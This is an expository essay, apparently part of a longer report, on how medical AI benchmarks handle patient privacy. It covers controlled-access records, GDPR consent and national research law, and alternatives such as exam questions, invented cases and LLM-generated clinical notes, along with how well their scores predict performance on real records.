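The Belgian team does not share the real notes, their annotations or the weights of the model trained on them, even on request. Weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can retain fragments of the training text. The team instead published 6,793 synthetic notes in Dutch and 7,000 in English, and models trained only on these notes. Anyone can rerun the tests on the synthetic notes, but the researchers caution that the scores do not show how well the software would work on real notes.

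A closed environment can run on a commercial cloud instead of a computer inside the hospital. The Antwerp notes stayed in a restricted research environment on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the team tested the general-practice notes on an isolated machine rented from Google. Its protection depends on who can log in, what can leave, and what the cloud company may do with the data.

### The European Health Data Space

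EU law will soon offer a similar route to health records across the member states. *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) establishes the European Health Data Space and includes rules on secondary use, which means using health data for purposes other than treating the patient. Researchers and companies will apply for a permit to a health data access body, which each member state must designate. The body normally has three months to decide on a complete application.

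The permitted purposes include public health, policy-making, official statistics, education and scientific research. Research includes training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including AI systems, according to A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems*. A developer could therefore test an AI system on records from a hospital it has never worked with. The regulation forbids other uses, such as advertising and decisions that harm the people in the data.

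Users will receive anonymised data if that is enough for their purpose, and otherwise pseudonymised data without the key. They must work in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system that controls who enters and what they do there. They may not try to re-identify anyone and may download only non-personal data. A developer could therefore take out a model's score, but not the patients' cases unless they were anonymous. This makes the system suitable for testing models on real records, but much less so for producing a public test set.

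Patients do not have to agree in advance. They may opt out at any time without giving a reason, and may later reverse the decision. An opt-out applies to permits issued afterwards, so it does not remove a patient's data from projects that already have a permit. Member states may make exceptions to the opt-out for certain public-interest purposes.

The regulation entered into force in March 2025 and applies generally from 26 March 2027, but most of the rules on secondary use start on 26 March 2029. They extend to some other kinds of data, including genetic and clinical trial data, in March 2031. *Regulation 2025/327* (EU Monitor, 2025) lists key dates as late as 2035. For the next few years, developers will still mostly depend on arrangements with individual hospitals and on national schemes.

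### What outsiders cannot check

The main drawback of closed records is that readers have to trust the team that ran the test. Saukkoriipi and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the clinical texts private "limits full external reproducibility". In their study, one oncologist wrote the reference answers, then repeated the work two months later and gave the same answer in 87.4 per cent of cases. The team discarded the rest. This made the reference answers more reliable, but it may also have made the test easier by removing the most ambiguous questions, and readers cannot check this without the texts.

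The scoring software marked 78 of the best model's answers as wrong, but the same oncologist reviewed them and found that 15 were correct. Nobody rechecked the answers the software had accepted, except where two wordings of a question led to different results. An outside doctor with access to the records might find mistakes among the accepted answers, or disagree with some reference answers, but the Finnish rules do not allow such access.

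Tests on PhysioNet are easier to check because any researcher who meets the conditions can repeat them. The team behind the abdominal test also maintains a public leaderboard, according to Springer Nature Communities' *We Need More Realistic Benchmarks for AI Models in Medicine*. But journalists and patient groups would struggle to qualify under an agreement that permits only scientific research. A patient cannot simply look to see whether her own case is in the collection, and independent auditors cannot search the files for leftover names as freely as they searched the image collection CommonPool.

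The benefits of restricting access are hard to measure as well. The release notes for CARMEN-I and MIMIC-IV list technical changes but not breaches or reports of leftover identifiers, so outsiders cannot tell how often users have broken the rules or how often the duty to report has protected someone.

### Sending cases to commercial models

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) concluded that MIMIC's rules prohibited sending cases to companies' online models, so they did not test ChatGPT, GPT-4 or Google's Med-PaLM. The best model they tested diagnosed 73 per cent of cases correctly when given all the information at once, against 89 per cent for doctors. The models tested date from 2023 and are long out of date, but even in 2024 the study could not show whether the strongest models of the time would have done better.

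Newer studies have the same gap. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* (2026) reports a test on the records of patients with a blood cancer. Privacy requirements limited the researchers to models they could run locally, and they say it is unknown how proprietary models would compare on the task. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025), researchers tested commercial models on published case reports because such models generally cannot process private notes. Using published reports keeps patients' notes away from the companies, but makes it more likely that the models saw the test cases during training.

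PhysioNet has never completely ruled out online models. Its *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) states that the agreement prohibits sending data to third parties, including through an API, the interface one program uses to send requests to another. It then suggests Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service for researchers who want to use GPT models, provided that they opt out of human review of the data. Hager's team, writing a year later, either read the rules more strictly or could not use that service.

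PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) prohibits outside services from storing MIMIC data and strongly recommends models that researchers run on their own machines. Anyone who uses a cloud service should verify that the provider does not keep the data, train on it or let employees read it. PhysioNet warns that even a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because the company's systems can log or temporarily store the text.

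The 2025 notice restates the ban on APIs and then gives conditions for using them. PhysioNet probably regards a service that keeps no data as a tool rather than a recipient, although it does not say so. Researchers must do the difficult job of confirming how a company handles data, which PhysioNet states it cannot verify itself. If they cannot confirm it either, they should not use the service.

### Taking the model to the records

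Supporters of controlled access have two main replies. One is to move the model instead of the records, as the Finnish team did with downloadable models. This requires suitable hardware, and two of the team's 16 chosen models needed more than the 160 gigabytes of graphics memory it had. The team measured memory use beforehand with artificial text on a separate, open system, so no patient data had to leave the closed environment for these measurements.

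A company that does not release its model could install it inside a hospital's closed environment, but would then have to trust the hospital or its cloud provider with the weights. The same problem will arise in the European Health Data Space, because a program that sent patients' cases from a secure environment to a company's server would be taking personal data out, which the rules forbid.

A trusted party could also keep the cases, run other people's models on them and publish only the scores. The MIMIC-IV team already has some of what this requires. In November 2022 it removed 15,748 patients from the dataset to keep as an internal test set, and it changed the selection two months later. But those patients had been in earlier releases, so some users may still have their records. A hidden test would be more secure if it used patients whose records had never been released.

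A trusted tester would still have to send the cases to any company that refuses to hand over its model. But one organisation could negotiate and check a single strict contract, which is more realistic than expecting every researcher to do so. The tester should also have no commercial interest in the outcome. The ClinEdge graders, who may sell evaluation on their hidden cases, have a reason besides fair testing to keep them hidden.

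La Leaderboard's team could have played this role for the two Spanish sets. It ran every model itself, so it could have produced the scores without anyone publishing the doctors' case narratives. Readers would then have had to trust its scores for LenguajeNatural.AI's own models.

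## The case for asking patients first

Some people think a patient should decide for herself whether her illness becomes a test question, even if nobody is likely to recognise her. In their view, it would not have been enough for La Leaderboard's team to keep the two Spanish sets private and publish only the scores, even though few people would then have read the case narratives.

The datasheets for the Spanish sets state that the patients agreed. But "consent" here can mean any of four permissions, and a patient may give one without the others.

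### Four permissions with the same name

Consent is one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR, so an organisation that can rely on one of the other five does not need consent.

Explicit consent is one of the exceptions in Article 9 to the ban on using health data. The patient has to express it in a clear statement, for example by signing a sentence that mentions her health data. A general remark in a hospital leaflet does not count. A developer that relies on consent to use a patient's case has to satisfy both Article 6 and Article 9, but one signature can do this.

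The duty of medical confidentiality is separate from data protection law and much older. In Spain, Law 41/2002 on patient autonomy gives everyone a right to confidentiality about their health and requires anyone who handles clinical records to keep them secret. A neurologist who describes a recognisable patient to a company without being released from confidentiality can break this duty even if the company has a legal basis under the GDPR.

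Research ethics committees and medical journals ask for a fourth permission, consent to take part in a study or to appear in a publication. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, adopted in draft on 15 April 2026, explain that consent to take part in research protects a person's dignity and integrity. This consent often doesn't meet the GDPR's conditions, so a researcher who wants to rely on it for data protection has to check that it does. One form can contain both consent requests if the patient can easily tell them apart, though particularly sensitive projects may need a separate form.

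Researchers can also ask for consent as an extra safeguard while relying on another legal basis, but the EDPB notes that they must then respect the answer. If the doctors behind the Spanish sets asked their patients for consent as a safeguard, any patient who refused should have been left out, even if the company could lawfully have included her.

### "This case will be published worldwide to test AI"

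Suppose the neurologist asks the woman with the drooping eyelid to agree to that sentence. Her consent is valid under the GDPR only if it is free, specific and informed, and if she can withdraw it. The controller must also be able to prove that she gave it.

A patient who depends on her neurologist for prescriptions and check-ups may find it hard to refuse a request to use her case in a test set. The European Data Protection Board does not think that being a patient prevents someone from consenting freely, but it advises against relying on consent if an illness severely affects the patient's capacity to give it. This could rule out some psychiatric and emergency cases. A hospital is also not allowed to make treatment depend on agreement to unrelated research. The neurologist can reduce the pressure by waiting until the patient's condition is stable and letting a colleague ask.

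The wording "to test AI" causes more difficulty, because it does not tell the patient who will run the tests or whether the company will test its own products. It is also narrower than the CC BY-NC-SA licence, which lets anyone translate the case or rewrite it for another non-commercial project. The ClinTreatES datasheet, which Grandury and colleagues print, lists the study of medical reasoning and decision-making as a possible use. The neurologist could fix this by asking the patient to agree to publication under an open licence, and giving AI testing as the reason. The patient would then be agreeing to a specific act, though nobody could list everything that strangers might later do with the case.

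For her consent to be informed, a patient needs to know who the controller is, what data they will use and why, and that she can change her mind. She also needs to know how anonymous the text will be. The EDPB warns researchers not to suggest that data will be anonymous if they will only be pseudonymised, so a doctor who keeps a list linking "case 17" to the patient should tell her about the list. If the data will be anonymous, researchers should explain beforehand that nobody will be able to retrieve them from an aggregated dataset later.

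### What withdrawal can still achieve

Under Article 7 of the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier uses unlawful, but the controller has to stop using the data on the basis of that consent. If it has no other legal basis for keeping the data, it must delete or anonymise them, and the EDPB expects it to confirm any erasure to the person.

Before she signs, a patient has to know that withdrawing consent to open publication will work only in part, because nobody can recall the copies others have downloaded. One could argue that such consent is therefore never valid. I doubt a court would go that far, since Article 7 regulates the controller's own use, and anyone who downloads personal data needs their own legal basis.

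A controller may try to refuse a request to erase a patient's data. Article 17 lets researchers keep data if erasing them would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB thinks this is easier to justify in a project with few participants, where each one matters a lot to the result. ClinDiagnosES has 62 cases, so its makers could try this argument, but it would be weak because 61 cases would work almost as well and testers could recalculate the old scores. Controllers who expect to refuse erasure requests should tell people in advance.

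### Broad consent

Hospitals often do not know at the time of treatment which projects will later need a patient's record. Recital 33 of the GDPR therefore allows for what researchers call broad consent, where people agree to an area of research instead of a single project. The alternative is dynamic consent, in which researchers ask the patient again whenever a new project or stage begins.

The EDPB accepts broad consent under certain conditions. "Scientific research" is too vague a purpose, but medical research on cancer or genetic research to find better treatments would be specific enough. Before each project, the controller has to check that it falls within the research area patients agreed to and that they could reasonably expect it. If not, the controller should ask them for consent again.

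Researchers also have to make up for the vagueness of the original request. They should publish details of each project, for example on a website, and let patients subscribe to updates. They should consider a time limit, an independent body to review new projects, or a neutral trustee to control access. In *Public consultation response*, Rieger and colleagues (2026), researchers in Germany and Denmark, welcomed the EDPB's draft because it could help clarify broad consent and other long-standing uncertainties. The EDPB closed the consultation on 25 June.

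One of the draft's examples is a network of university hospitals that makes pseudonymised treatment data available to researchers. Patients consent to research in a list of medical disciplines. The hospitals add new data for five years, after which they ask for consent again if the patient returns. An ethics committee approves each project, and patients can read about all the projects online.

A hospital could run a medical AI test set in the same way. Its patients might agree to "testing software that diagnoses neurological disease", and a committee could check each developer's request. If anyone can download the cases, nobody checks whether a new project fits what the patients agreed to, or tells them about it. Broad consent therefore suits controlled access much better than open release.

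### Why ask if the law does not require it?

If a case narrative is truly anonymous, the GDPR gives the patient no say over its publication, but the ethical reasons for asking her do not depend on whether others can identify her.

The simplest reason to ask is respect. A patient who tells a neurologist about her double vision does so to get treatment, not to supply a test set. She may also recognise her own history on a website, perhaps with a remark about her drinking or her failure to take her tablets, and feel exposed even if no other reader could identify her. Anonymisation does not prevent this, but showing her the text first would.

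Commercial use is another reason to ask patients first. LenguajeNatural.AI is a company with its own models on the leaderboard. The licence bans commercial use by people who receive the cases, but this ban does not bind the company as licensor. A patient might happily help a university but object to helping a company, or want something in return.

Surveys suggest that many patients see this difference. Aggarwal, Farag and colleagues (2021), in *Patient Perceptions on Data Sharing and Applying Artificial Intelligence to Health Care Data*, surveyed 408 patients in Britain. About 78 per cent were comfortable sharing health data with the National Health Service and 66 per cent with universities, but only 26 per cent with commercial organisations such as technology companies. Large majorities supported AI research on health data at universities if researchers addressed concerns about privacy,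 re-identification and consent. The questions were general, and patients might be more cautious if they saw their own case ready for publication.

There is also evidence that people act on such concerns. In June 2021, after a plan to collect records from family doctors drew protests, more than a million people in England opted out of sharing their records for research and planning, according to the health service's counts. The health service postponed the plan. Asking people takes time, but a project that loses their trust can lose far more data than it would from a few refusals.

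### The precedent of published case reports

Medical journals have dealt with much the same problem for decades, because a case report also makes one patient's story public. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, tells authors to leave out identifying details that are not essential. If a patient has to be identifiable, authors need her written consent, must show her the manuscript, and should tell her if the material may appear on the internet. If anonymity is in doubt, they should ask for consent anyway.

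The CARE guidelines, a 2013 checklist for writing case reports, include an item on whether the patient gave informed consent. They also encourage authors to add the patient's view of the treatment. *BMJ Case Reports* requires a signed consent form. The BMJ's form warns patients that complete anonymity cannot be guaranteed, since a relative or someone who looked after them in hospital might recognise them. Patients can withdraw consent only before publication.

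Many journals require a patient's consent before they publish a case report. This is their own policy, so it does not show what the GDPR requires. But a diagnostic test question is often a case report with the diagnosis removed, and it is hard to see why patients should have fewer rights over the question than over the report. Asking is also workable for a small test set, because its makers are in almost the same position as doctors who write up a single patient, and those doctors routinely ask.

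When developers reuse published reports, the question is whether consent to a journal article extends to an AI test. Consent forms may mention reuse under an open licence, but older ones often do not. Developers also cannot easily rely on the Article 9 exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", because the EDPB sets a high threshold and looks for a clear, deliberate act by that person. A post by a friend or relative does not qualify. A patient who signs a consent form plays a larger part in publication, but the doctor still decides what to publish and where.

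### Refusals, missing patients and lost contact

The main scientific objection to asking patients first is that those who agree may differ from those who do not. *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network* (Tu, Willison and colleagues, 2004) describes a stroke registry that had to ask each patient for consent. It enrolled about 39 per cent of eligible patients in its first phase and 51 per cent in its second. About 7 per cent of enrolled patients died in hospital, compared with 22 per cent of the others, partly because many patients died or went home before a nurse could ask them.

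A test set that leaves out the sickest patients could make a model look safer than it is, but the size of this effect is hard to predict. *Written Informed Consent and Selection Bias in Observational Studies Using Medical Records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 17 studies covering 161,604 patients, about two thirds of whom consented. Patients who consented differed from those who did not in age, sex, health and other characteristics, but not consistently in one direction.

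Rules on capacity to consent can also limit which patients a study includes. In one of the EDPB's examples, an institute studying a neurological disease consults a patients' organisation and then excludes people who are too ill to consent. This protects them, but leaves the study without data on the most severe cases. National law may let a relative or guardian decide instead.

Asking patients is harder when the records are old, because some patients will have moved, changed their telephone numbers or died. The GDPR does not protect the dead, but a doctor's duty of confidentiality usually continues after the patient's death, so a hospital may still need to consult the family or follow national rules.

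I find these objections convincing for large collections and rather weak for small ones. The abdominal test built from MIMIC covers 2,400 emergency patients, and contacting all of them years later would have been expensive and probably unsuccessful. For the Spanish sets, doctors picked a few dozen cases by hand. Their selection was never representative, so a few refusals would hardly have biased it further. If a patient refuses, the neurologist can often choose another with the same disease.

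Another objection is that an organisation may treat a patient's consent as permission to take less care over anonymisation, while the patient may believe that she controls what happens next. The GDPR does not allow this, because Article 89 requires safeguards for research whatever the legal basis. The EDPB lists anonymising data before publication among those safeguards.

### Using cases without consent

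Article 9(2)(j) of the GDPR lifts the ban on processing health data for scientific research without requiring consent, but only if an EU or national law authorises the processing. That law must be proportionate and provide specific measures to protect people. The researcher also needs a legal basis under Article 6 and must apply the safeguards in Article 89, which include using anonymous data if it is good enough for the purpose, and otherwise pseudonymised data if possible.

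The project also has to be genuine research. The EDPB's draft proposes six signs of this: a systematic method, ethical standards, results that others can check, independent and qualified researchers, the aim of adding to general knowledge, and a real prospect of doing so. A project with all six is treated as research unless there is reason to think otherwise. If some are missing, the people running the project have to justify calling it research. One example of research in the draft is a start-up that studies bias in AI models with a university, under ethics review, and publishes the results. The draft does not count a retailer's analysis of its customers for marketing as research.

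A test set for medical AI could meet the criteria for research, since companies can do research for profit and publishing a test lets others check results. LenguajeNatural.AI would have had more trouble proving that it met them, because its datasheets mention no research plan and name no ethics committee.

EU legislators may soon settle part of this question. The Digital Omnibus would put a definition of scientific research into the GDPR for the first time, as Wyber (2026) notes in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*. Science Europe argues in its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November, that the definition should depend on the nature and methods of the work, not on its expected contribution to innovation. The association also wants the definition to cover research that checks whether earlier results hold up. If legislators agree, that would help people who build tests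 to compare models.

Under Article 6, a public hospital would normally rely on a task in the public interest as its legal basis, because public authorities cannot use legitimate interests for their official tasks. A company would more likely choose legitimate interests. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interests, finalised on 10 November, set three conditions. The interest must be lawful, clear and real. The company must need the personal data, meaning that no less intrusive method would work as well. The patients' interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest.

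Research counts heavily in that last comparison. According to APD's *Europe sets after six years how to reuse health data in research* (2026), Spain's data protection agency also accepts legitimate interests as a basis for research, including commercial research, if the organisation weighs the interests involved. A company that publishes recognisable cases would struggle with the second condition, because it could test models on the same cases without publishing them. Either way, it needs an exception under Article 9.

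The original purpose of the records is less of a problem. The GDPR presumes that research is compatible with the purpose for which the data were first collected, so a hospital does not need to show that testing AI resembles treating patients.

### Spain

In Spain, Article 16 of Law 41/2002 requires anyone who uses clinical records for research or teaching to keep identifying details separate from clinical ones, so that patients normally remain anonymous. Patients can agree to waive this separation. The law also exempts the kinds of health research regulated by the seventeenth additional provision of Organic Law 3/2018, Spain's data protection act.

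That provision lets patients consent to broad areas of research connected with a medical or research speciality, much as the EDPB's draft does. Researchers who have consent for one project may reuse the data in a related area if an ethics committee approves and they inform the patients both on the institution's website and by electronic notice.

The provision also allows health research on pseudonymised data without consent, under several conditions:

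- The people who pseudonymise the data and keep the key must be separate from the research team, both technically and in their work.
- Only the research team may have access, after promising confidentiality and promising not to re-identify anyone.
- The team must take specific security measures against re-identification and against access by outsiders.
- A research ethics committee must report on the project beforehand. If there is none, the data protection officer or another qualified expert does so.

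Research under Article 89 also requires an impact assessment that covers the risk of re-identification.

A hospital and a company could work within these rules. The hospital would pseudonymise the cases and hold the key, and the company would test models on them in private. The doctors' role would need some thought, because a neurologist who edits the records, holds the key and helps design the test might count as part of both the hospital and the company.

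Publication is much harder to justify. A public download gives access to everyone, including people who have promised nothing, so it cannot satisfy the condition that only the research team may see the data. Spain's 2007 law on biomedical research also requires researchers to get a participant's prior express consent if they cannot publish their results without identifying that person. The Spanish rules therefore allow a patient's case to be put on the open web only if it is truly anonymous or she has consented.

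### Germany and Italy

Section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows research on health data without consent if it is necessary and the researcher's interests substantially outweigh the patient's. But the same section lets researchers publish personal data only with the person's consent, or if publication is indispensable for presenting research on events of contemporary history. That exception does not cover a neurology test question, so publishing one that contains a patient's personal data requires the patient's consent.

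Italy has traditionally given consent a larger role in medical research. Section 110 of its data protection code lets researchers proceed without consent when, for example, contacting patients is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. They must then obtain a favourable opinion from an ethics committee and follow safeguards set by the data protection authority. A 2025 law on AI makes it easier for public bodies, non-profit organisations and companies working with them to reuse health data that contains no direct identifiers. However, another article of the data protection code forbids releasing health data to the public.

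The EDPB cites the German and Italian research provisions as examples of national exceptions, but has not reviewed them. Since the datasheets for the Spanish sets do not name the countries, any of these laws, or several others, might apply to a particular case. A company that collects cases from more than one country has to check each doctor's national rules. Asking every patient for consent to publication would address the strictest requirement in Spain and Germany, but the company would still have to make those checks.

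### What the consent form should have contained

For the patients' consent to cover open publication, the form would have needed at least the following:

- The name and contact details of each controller, and of the data protection officer if there was one.
- The full text of the case as the company would publish it, so that the patient could correct it or ask the doctor to remove something.
- A statement that the company would put the text on Hugging Face, where people anywhere in the world could download it, and that it would serve to test AI models, including the company's own.
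- An explanation of the licence in ordinary language. Others could share and adapt the case for non-commercial purposes, and the company could not take that permission back.
- An honest description of the remaining risk. The doctor had removed names and similar details, but someone who knew the patient might still recognise her, and the hospital still had the original record.
- An address for withdrawal, with a clear account of its limits. The company could remove the case from its own page but could not delete other people's copies, and AI developers might already have trained models on it.
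- Information on how long the company would keep the data, and on the right to complain to a data protection authority.
- A promise that refusing would not affect the patient's care.

The form should also have had separate lines for the patient to sign. One would give explicit consent to the use of her health data, another would release the doctor from confidentiality for this text, and a third would permit publication. A patient could then let the company test models on her case in private but refuse publication.

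If a patient withdrew consent, there would still need to be a way to find her case. The simplest is to give her a copy of the published text when it comes out. She could then point to her case, and nobody would have to keep a list linking patients to case numbers.

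## The case for test sets without patient records

If a test set describes no real patients, nobody has to ask for consent or work out how to remove a case later. The fourth position is therefore to keep hospital records out of most test sets. The GDPR gives this view some support, because a company that relies on legitimate interests will struggle to show that it needs personal data if an invented case would test a model just as thoroughly.

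Developers mainly use four substitutes for patient records: examination questions, patients invented by doctors, published case reports, and notes written by language models. Some of these still contain information about real patients, and all of them lack some of the detail and disorder of a real record.

### Examination questions

National examinations for doctors are a convenient source because the questions already exist and come with official answers. *EuropeMedQA Study Protocol* (Causio, De Vita and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to collect questions from licensing and residency examinations in Italy, France, Spain and Portugal. Six doctors will extract the questions with help from ChatGPT, and six researchers will check them. The team will also translate the questions into English to see whether models do better in that language.

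The team writes "Not applicable" under ethical considerations, because the examinations are public and contain no patient data. This is probably right for the text. An examiner may have had a real patient in mind, but an exam question usually gives only a few typical findings. The set will also include images such as electrocardiograms, which often come from real patients. A stranger could hardly identify someone from an unlabelled electrocardiogram, but could more easily do so from a photograph of a face or a tattoo.

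Researchers can also send examination questions to any company's model. Causio and colleagues plan to send theirs to OpenAI and Anthropic over the internet. PhysioNet's rules make it difficult to do the same with hospital records.

Examinations test knowledge and reasoning under test conditions, and do not reflect the mix of cases that doctors see. The best models also have little room left to improve on them. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports scores between 92 and 99 per cent for four models on MedQA, a set in the style of the US licensing examination. On another set of medical questions, the same models scored 97 to 99 per cent in German and 79 to 93 per cent in Yoruba. Examinations may therefore still expose weaknesses in languages with little online text, but they probably reveal less in the larger European languages.

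Some of the high scores could come from memory. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes a test of 14 models on 3,076 questions, in which the strongest models could reconstruct a quarter of the hidden questions from the answer options alone. Their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorisation does not explain most of their success. Causio and colleagues call their set contamination-resistant, but the examination papers are already public and they will publish the finished set too.

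The multiple-choice format is a separate problem because a model can sometimes work out the answer from the options. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, added more than 15,000 questions to a Polish set and changed the format in four ways to make this shortcut less useful. They found little sign of contamination, but concluded that standard multiple-choice scores do not reliably reflect medical competence.

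### Patients invented by doctors

Invented patients allow longer and more realistic questions. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, includes LongHealth, a set of 400 multiple-choice questions about 20 fictional patients with files of 5,090 to 6,754 words each. Some questions test whether the model can find a fact in the file, and others test whether it recognises that it cannot answer when the testers leave out the patient's documents. A real file of that length would contain far more clues to the patient's identity than a short case narrative, but researchers can publish a fictional file in full.

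An invented case can still identify a real patient if it is based too closely on her. If a neurologist takes a woman with a drooping eyelid, changes her age from 47 to 52 and moves her to another town, the rest of the story is still hers and a neighbour might recognise it. Starting from a textbook description of the disease or combining features of several patients is safer.

OpenAI's HealthBench tests models on 5,000 conversations about health instead of patient files, and doctors wrote the criteria for marking the answers. Its successor, HealthBench Professional, is closer to practice. According to Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations that doctors in 50 countries held with a chatbot. However, a doctor who asks a chatbot about a patient on the ward may describe her in enough detail for a colleague to recognise her, so OpenAI would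 have to check these conversations for privacy risks in much the same way as case narratives.

Invented cases tend to be less realistic than patient records. An author who knows the diagnosis tends to include the clues that lead to it, and may leave out the irrelevant tests, abbreviations and copied mistakes that fill real records. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) treats synthetic data, with LongHealth as the example, as a threat to clinical reliability and uses MIMIC notes instead.

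Second, an invented patient has no later course of illness to check an answer against, so the score depends on doctors' criteria and on whoever applies them. Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, while doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. The chatbot's answers met more of the criteria, but this does not show that patients would have done better.

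The model that applies the criteria can also change the score. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) had two OpenAI models mark the same answers to 500 HealthBench questions. One gave an average of 24.7 out of 100 and the other gave 42.0.

### Published case reports

Test sets built from case reports don't need hospital records, but they still use real patients' cases. In *CUPCase*, Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues (2025) built a test of diagnosis from 3,562 reports that a BMC journal published between 2012 and 2020. They extracted the description of each case and had a language model delete the diagnosis and any later treatment.

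When the team read 35 of the edited cases, five still named the diagnosis. After a second round of deletion, it found no such mistakes in another 35 cases. The failure rate could still be about 8 per cent, or nearly 300 cases in the whole set, because the sample was so small. The same uncertainty remains when someone checks de-identification by reading a few dozen texts.

For a multiple-choice version, the team added three wrong answers from a list of 94,766 diagnoses, choosing those closest in meaning to the right one. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the right diagnosis in 87.9 per cent of cases. It kept 87 per cent of that performance when given only the first fifth of each text, which Perets and colleagues take as a sign that models could help with early diagnosis. But the model's training data may have included some of the reports.

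The CUPCase reports are useful because they describe rare diseases and unusual reactions to treatment, but patients with these are also the easiest to recognise. Removing the journal's name from a case gives little protection, because anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine and find the article, which often lists the hospital and the doctors who treated the patient.

Most of these patients probably consented to a journal article, which is not the same as agreeing to the use of their case in a test set. Using a report in a test set adds little to the risk that someone identifies the patient, because the article is already public, but it creates copies that the journal cannot correct.

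### Notes written by language models

A language model can write thousands of clinical notes in a few days. Whether the notes contain personal data depends on the model's training data and instructions.

The safest approach starts from simulated patients. In SimSUM (Rabaey, 2024), GPT-4o wrote notes about patients whose symptoms and illnesses came from a statistical model. The team renamed the dataset, originally called SynSUM, to avoid confusion with synthetic data made from real data. The process used no hospital records, so a real patient could appear only by coincidence or because GPT-4o's training data included information about them.

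Teixeira Lopes and Félix (2026) used real notes in two ways to build the open Portuguese set *LusoClin*. They further trained a small version of Meta's Llama model on 1,000 Brazilian clinical notes and 281 neurology cases from Portugal, all anonymised by their suppliers. They then gave the model up to four of the Brazilian notes as examples each time they asked it to write new ones. The model produced 100,000 notes in about 18 days. Many were in Brazilian Portuguese, so the team replaced Brazilian expressions and discarded the notes that still did not pass as European Portuguese, which left 54,518.

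A model trained or prompted in this way can repeat its sources. If a town or a rare combination of illnesses remained in an original note, it could appear in a synthetic one. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation also apply a "No Inference" criterion, which concerns what someone could deduce about a real person, even if no passage was copied.

To check for copying, Teixeira Lopes and Félix compared 1,000 synthetic notes with the 1,000 Brazilian ones. They converted each note into numbers that represent its meaning and measured how similar the notes were. The average similarity was 0.052, where identical notes score 1, and the team had set 0.5 as the limit for privacy. This is weak evidence that nothing was copied, because the average covers about a million pairs, and one synthetic note copied word for word would raise it by only about one millionth. The limit also comes from a study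 of synthetic tables, not text, and the team did not compare its notes with the 281 Portuguese cases. Finding the closest real note for each synthetic one and searching for shared phrases would be more useful.

*Dataset of synthetic clinical notes in European Portuguese* (Félix and Teixeira Lopes, 2025), a repository page, describes a process "ensuring no real patient data is included". Yet the downloads it lists include the requests that the team sent to the model. If the team published those requests in full, the files contain the Brazilian example notes, and the privacy of the synthetic set would then depend on how well the suppliers had anonymised them. Anyone may copy at least some of the synthetic notes, because *Synthetic Subset* (2025), a file of those used in the evaluation, has a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use.

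The synthetic notes are not very realistic either. Doctors and medical students judged whether notes were real or synthetic. Where two judges agreed, they took only 3 of 35 synthetic notes for real, but they also called 4 of 6 real notes synthetic. Overall, the judges agreed with each other no more often than chance would predict. Their comments, which pointed to medical errors and missing information, are more informative than these counts.

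Another method is to have a model rewrite real notes, as Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) did with 4.6 million notes from MIMIC in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*. Each new note still describes one particular patient. The models sometimes filled the gaps left by de-identification with invented names and dates. These hide any real ones the hospital missed, as the invented details in CARMEN-I do.

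### Do the scores carry over to real records?

The most direct recent comparison is *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same ten models on all three kinds of question, using Chinese-language material. Doctors wrote the questions and marking criteria, and the last group of questions uses real laboratory reports without identifying details.

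| Part of the test | Questions | What the model receives | Scores of the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question | 97.5 to 99.7% |
| Written cases | 852 | A clinical question and the facts needed to answer it | 29.2 to 65.8% |
| Real laboratory reports | 365 | A full report, little background and no stated problem | 18.2 to 44.7% |

The knowledge questions did not help in choosing between models, since at most seven answers separated the best from the worst. The written cases did separate them, but were a poor predictor of their order on real reports. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max came third on written cases and ninth on real reports, while OpenEvidence, a system built for doctors, came seventh on written cases and first on real reports. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.19, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

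With only ten models, the true correlation could lie anywhere between −0.51 and 0.73. The two groups of questions also differed in more than their origin, as the prompts with real reports were about seven times as long and the marking criteria were different. Models lost many points for failing to state the relevant medical rule and name a source for it, which a doctor might not always need. The study therefore shows that scores on written cases are an unsafe guide to performance on these reports, but it doesn't show that using real data caused the difference.

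Ren and colleagues compared examination-style questions with hospital records. Their test, MR-Bench, uses 1,000 admissions from MIMIC-IV, and models must choose the missing medicine or the right procedures from eight options. GPT-5, the best model in the study, scored 64.1 per cent. After further training on medical material, some small models did better on examinations but worse on records. Google's MedGemma, for example, beat the general model it was based on by 17 per cent on the examination-style sets but fell 27 per cent below it on MR-Bench.

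Overall, however, when the study's 19 small models were ranked by average score, their rankings on the examination-style sets and the hospital records had a correlation of about 0.66, and the same model came first on both. Examination scores are therefore some help in drawing up a shortlist, but a poor way to make the final choice. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) similarly treats them as an early signal that is insufficient to show readiness for clinical use.

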